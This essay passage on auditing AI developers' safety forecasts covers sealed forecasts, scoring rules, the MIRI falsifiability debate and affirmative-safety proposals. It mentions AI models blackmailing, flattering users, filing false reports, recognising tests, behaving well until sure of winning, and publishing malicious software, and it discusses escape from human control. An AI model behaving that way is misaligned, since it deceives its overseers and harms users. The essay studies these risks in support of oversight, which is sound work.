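The outcome may depend on what the checker is allowed to see and publish. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave the six-person team unable to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI should say now that it won't treat an inconclusive result as a pass, because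 a team that can't see the relevant records would probably miss subversion.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a voluntary commitment to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have not started work. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should audit.

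Only the European Commission can impose a serious penalty. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*). Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. But the Commission fines developers for breaking the law, and a developer that badly underestimates its model's rate of misbehaviour hasn't necessarily broken it.

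California comes closer to enforcing developers' own promises. A state law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its published framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could encourage companies to make vaguer promises, which are harder to break. To prevent that, legislators would also have to require specific claims.

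Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature for a similar reason. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a good reason not to expect a simple verdict on that danger, but a weaker objection to auditing claims about common misbehaviour, for which OpenAI has already published forecasts and counts.

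### A procedure that could work

A developer and an outside evaluator could start with the kinds of misbehaviour that are frequent enough to count:

1. **Seal the forecast.** The developer gives the evaluator its claim, forecast, grading instructions and planned response. It also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, which would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The people who decide on the release can read the forecast. The engineers who adjust the safeguards can't, so they can't steer the rate towards it.
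2. **Measure independently.** The evaluator chooses the sample and runs the grader inside the company's systems, where users' conversations stay private. People check some of the replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. The evaluator also records every change to the product during the test.
3. **Publish the comparison.** On a date fixed beforehand, the evaluator publishes the forecast, the count and the baseline. The company can redact customers' data but not these three numbers.
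4. **Carry out the response.** The developer does what it promised for that result.

Chan suggests a range of responses that a regulator could use when a developer forecasts badly. It could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer forecasts better. For the coding assistant, where the developer forecast 60 false reports and the previous version's rate implied 90, the agreed responses might be:

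| False reports in 50,000 sessions | Response |
|---|---|
| 74 or fewer | Release the assistant more widely |
| 75 to 82 | Release it more widely, but run more tests before the next version, because the forecast did no better than the baseline |
| 83 to 121 | Hold the release at its present size and test a new sample |
| 122 or more | Return to the previous version until a corrected one passes |

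The developer pays less for a poor forecast than for a harmful product.

A response fixed in advance can turn out to be a mistake, for example if a logging fault counted 50 sessions twice. The procedure therefore needs exceptions, but the evaluator should grant them in writing, and only for evidence that would have been just as convincing if the count had been low. The developer should hold the release until the evaluator decides.

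### Do penalties reward timid forecasts?

Chan worried that penalties for underestimates would lead developers to forecast danger everywhere. A scoring rule penalizes overestimates too, using a formula that calculates the penalty from the forecast and its outcome. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe.

Suppose a developer makes safety claims about 20 kinds of misbehaviour and gives the probability that each claim will fail. Two of the 20 then fail. One common rule, the Brier score, charges the square of the error. If the developer gave a claim a 10 per cent chance of failing, it pays 0.9², or 0.81, if the claim fails and 0.1², or 0.01, if it holds. The logarithmic rule, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, charges −ln of the probability that the developer gave to what happened. These are the totals for developers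 who gave every claim the same chance of failing:

| Stated chance of failure | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (overconfident) | 1.96 | 9.4 |
| 10% (accurate) | 1.80 | 6.5 |
| 25% (baseline, from earlier models) | 2.25 | 8.0 |
| 50% (timid) | 5.00 | 13.9 |

A developer that avoids risk by predicting no change does worst under both rules. Its prediction copies the baseline and gains nothing over it, so its caution also shows up in the score.

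The logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster more heavily than the Brier score does for failures it considered nearly impossible. As a result, the developer that saw only a 1 per cent chance of failure beats the baseline under the Brier score but does worse than the baseline under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule seems better suited to safety, where false confidence usually does more harm than excessive caution. However, a single failure after a forecast of zero brings an infinite penalty under this rule, so the evaluator may have to set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1 per cent.

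A scoring rule encourages honesty only if the developer cares most about the score. If an honest forecast of a 40 per cent chance of failure would delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer may prefer to write 5 per cent and accept a bad score later. The evaluator can reduce this temptation by making its own sealed forecast from the same evidence. If the two forecasts differ widely, the release should wait until the developer and the evaluator have found out why.

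## Do warnings of danger have to meet the same standard?

A developer that has to seal its forecasts and publish the ones that fail could fairly ask its critics to do the same. But some critics predict that advanced AI will kill everyone, and that prediction can't be tested by waiting to see whether it comes true.

### The complaint against MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training methods like today's will produce AI systems with aims very unlike human ones. They expect such a system, once it is powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

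Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a theory about training ought to predict something about the systems that already exist. If it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". (The three run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote *Declare and Justify*.)

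Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing models. An online appendix lists six kinds of case, including blackmail by a Claude model, a ChatGPT update that made it flatter its users, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is human, since people also blackmail and flatter each other and some admire Hitler, and that the models rarely behave this way.

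The two sides also disagree about whether good behaviour is evidence of good aims. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims, because its developer trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone could suspect that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

By Bayes' rule, if an incident would raise the probability of the alarming theory, a period without incidents must lower it, though perhaps by much less. Suppose an incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any month if the theory is true and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. One incident favours the theory by 5 to 1. A month without one counts against the theory by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1, but 24 such months in a row count against it by nearly 8 to 1.

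Yudkowsky and Soares can treat a single friendly conversation with a model as almost worthless evidence against their theory. They can dismiss millions of such conversations only if they think a model with alien aims would have been just as friendly, in which case the conversations don't test the theory.

### If both sides expect the same thing

MIRI's defenders can reply that these conversations haven't tested the reassuring theory either. If both sides expect chatbots to be friendly until superintelligence arrives, that friendliness isn't evidence for either side. Someone who still thinks a catastrophe unlikely must have other reasons, such as the good record of earlier technologies, and those reasons may be sound.

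This reply also weakens Barnett and colleagues' case for optimism. They expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes, and as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI system is able to kill everyone from the time after. Every success from GPT-1 to GPT-5 comes from the first period. Engineers can test their methods only in that period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first try.

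Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time at a similar stage, when people can still see and correct mistakes. This is a real prediction, but if it failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to record it.

A second reply is that some dangers give no early signs. An AI system that planned to turn on people only when it was sure of winning would behave well until then. The warning also rests partly on the claim that nobody understands how such systems will work, so it would be odd to demand detailed forecasts from the people giving the warning. On this view, the lack of early predictions is inconvenient but isn't evidence that the warning is wrong.

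People who hold this view often add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. A beginner can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves.

However, physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of such atoms, and the chess program has beaten a great many people. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to point a telescope next month. All these predictions rest on regularities that people have already checked, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The second reply explains why a true warning might lack early tests, but it doesn't justify being 90 or 95 per cent confident in a warning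 that lacks them.

### Theories that forbid more than others

The first reply treats falsifiability as a relation between two theories: if they predict the same things, neither is more testable than the other. Popper's criterion applies to one theory at a time, and asks whether it rules out any possible observation. By that standard, these two claims differ:

- "No AI system will ever kill everyone." One catastrophe would refute this.
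- "An AI system will one day kill everyone." No number of quiet years would refute this.

So only the reassuring claim is falsifiable. But this gives it very little advantage, because nobody would survive to make the only observation that could refute it. A Bayesian would add that each year without a catastrophe counts slightly against the warning, as long as the person making it gave some probability to a catastrophe in that year.

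The asymmetry matters more for the theories behind the two claims. A theory that fits both friendly and hostile models, and both fast and slow progress, rules out very little, so it deserves little credit whatever happens. The same is true of the imaginary theory that allowed any deflection between 0 and 3 arcseconds. People who warn of catastrophe can avoid this problem by giving dates and probabilities.

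Yudkowsky has sometimes done so. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how soon an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano at less than 8 per cent. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

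Yudkowsky had given the result about twice the probability that Christiano had, a likelihood ratio of 2. Neither had thought very carefully about the question, and Christiano wrote that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. In any case, the bet was about how fast AI would improve, not whether it would be dangerous.

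They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Christiano offered to bet on several years of very fast economic growth before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet unless the world was about to end. This supports Barnett's complaint, although Yudkowsky was willing to look for a test.

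### Who has to produce the evidence?

Suppose an inspector suspects that a bridge is unsound, for a reason nobody has tested. The city may still close the bridge until its owner shows that it is safe. That decision puts the burden of proof on the owner, but it doesn't make the inspector's theory any better supported.

The dispute over MIRI often confuses whether the theory of alien aims is true with whether developers must show that their systems are safe. Barnett and colleagues may be right that the theory is poorly tested, but it doesn't follow that developers can go ahead without showing safety. Requiring developers to prove safety doesn't make the theory true either.

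*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes such a rule. Regulators would list the main risks and set an acceptable level for each, and a developer would have to show that it was keeping below them. The paper gives some example limits, for illustration only:

| Risk | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI systems escape human control | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon that threatens global security | 1 in 100,000 |
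| AI misinformation seriously threatens democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation causes an economic shock that society has not prepared for | 1 in 1,000 |

The proposal follows the practice of other dangerous industries. Designers of an American nuclear reactor must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. The paper also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier shuttle flights. Those flights ended safely, but Feynman said the erosion was a warning because the design didn't allow for it and nobody fully understood it. Similarly, a model's unexpected behavior can be a warning to its developer even when it does no harm.

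Developers could offer evidence that a model behaves well in varied and hostile tests, or that they can predict what it will do in new situations. They could also train some models to follow instructions only when they think someone is watching, mix these with honest models, and try to tell the two kinds apart by looking inside them, using only cases where both behave identically. A developer who couldn't tell them apart would clearly fail this last test.

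### Can anyone meet the burden?

The obvious objection is that nobody can show that a risk is as low as 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 independent deployments without a catastrophe, each of which could have ended in one. Nuclear engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves instead of watching it for 10,000 years, but AI developers have no comparable failure rates to work from. *Affirmative safety* itself says that formal guarantees for advanced models are rare and that models may recognise tests.

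The limit also needs to specify a time period and what it applies to. If it applies to each model separately, and companies release 50 such models, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 2,000.

If no evidence could satisfy the rule, it amounts to a ban, and its supporters should say so. Some of them would accept that. The paper reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent. That estimate covers AI in general, not one company's model, but it is at least 10,000 times the example limit for losing control. On those figures, safety is hard to prove, and the risk itself may also be above the limit.

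Whether a ban or a delay is worth its cost depends on more than the size of the risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the delay, r the share of that risk which the delay would remove, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of waiting. Then waiting is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times as large as C, the harm done by waiting. If a delay would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when p, the probability of the loss, is above 1 per cent. If it would remove only a hundredth, p has to be above 10 per cent. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause if only one of them expects researchers to use the time well. People who expect AI to cure diseases will also put a higher figure on C.

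A warning still has to meet some standard before it shifts the burden of proof, or anyone could stop any technology with a frightening story. It seems reasonable to ask for a mechanism that experts find plausible and some sign of it in existing systems. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they can hardly object that the danger is too far-fetched for them to be asked for evidence. For harms too rare to test, regulators would do better to require specific evidence, such as results from the search for deceptive models, than a probability that nobody can check.

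### Warnings with dates

Some people who warn about AI have published forecasts detailed enough to be wrong. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
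| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share that was fully correct fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, which is expected because each year in the story builds on the last.

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through Kokotajlo's essay with him. He had foreseen chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, AI agents, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He had also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations where an AI system could gain by treachery, and that people would argue about what the results meant.

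Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would come about, since he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024. His largest miss was his prediction of harm from a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for rival political groups. He says he was probably wrong about this, though he isn't sure how much covert influence there is. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. That is a reason to be cautious about any forecast of catastrophe that depends on how governments and companies will react.

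Kokotajlo then led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one ending, take control from humanity. In February 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of them:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
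| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They concluded that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the leap to superintelligence they had predicted for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By mid-2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent of what they had predicted.

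The forecasters graded themselves, and their choices affected the score. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent instead of 65, but nearly half of the predictions concern computing power, and the forecasters didn't want that to dominate the score. They had also published a graph that misstated their model's forecast for the length of coding task AI could complete. Actual progress was 66 per cent as fast as the graph showed and 104 per cent as fast as the model implied. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66 per cent is the fairer grade. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for reporting both figures.

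A forecast also needs a baseline. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, but most other people underestimated it.

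The essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted in 2024 that AI would match human abilities by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates two others as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

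Nearly all the predictions whose dates have passed concern how capable AI would become and how much money it would make. Someone who expected AI to be powerful and safe could have made the same predictions. The results are good evidence that these forecasters understand the speed of AI progress, but weak evidence that AI will turn against people. Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should count for something, but that *AI 2027* involves more technological changes than his earlier essay did.

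The two sides could bet on something closer to their disagreement. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. Someone who trusts developers to fix problems as they appear could predict that the rate will also fall in kinds of exercise developers haven't seen, while someone who expects AI to have alien aims could predict that it will fall only in exercises like the old ones. One of them would be wrong about existing models, although a superintelligent model might still behave differently.
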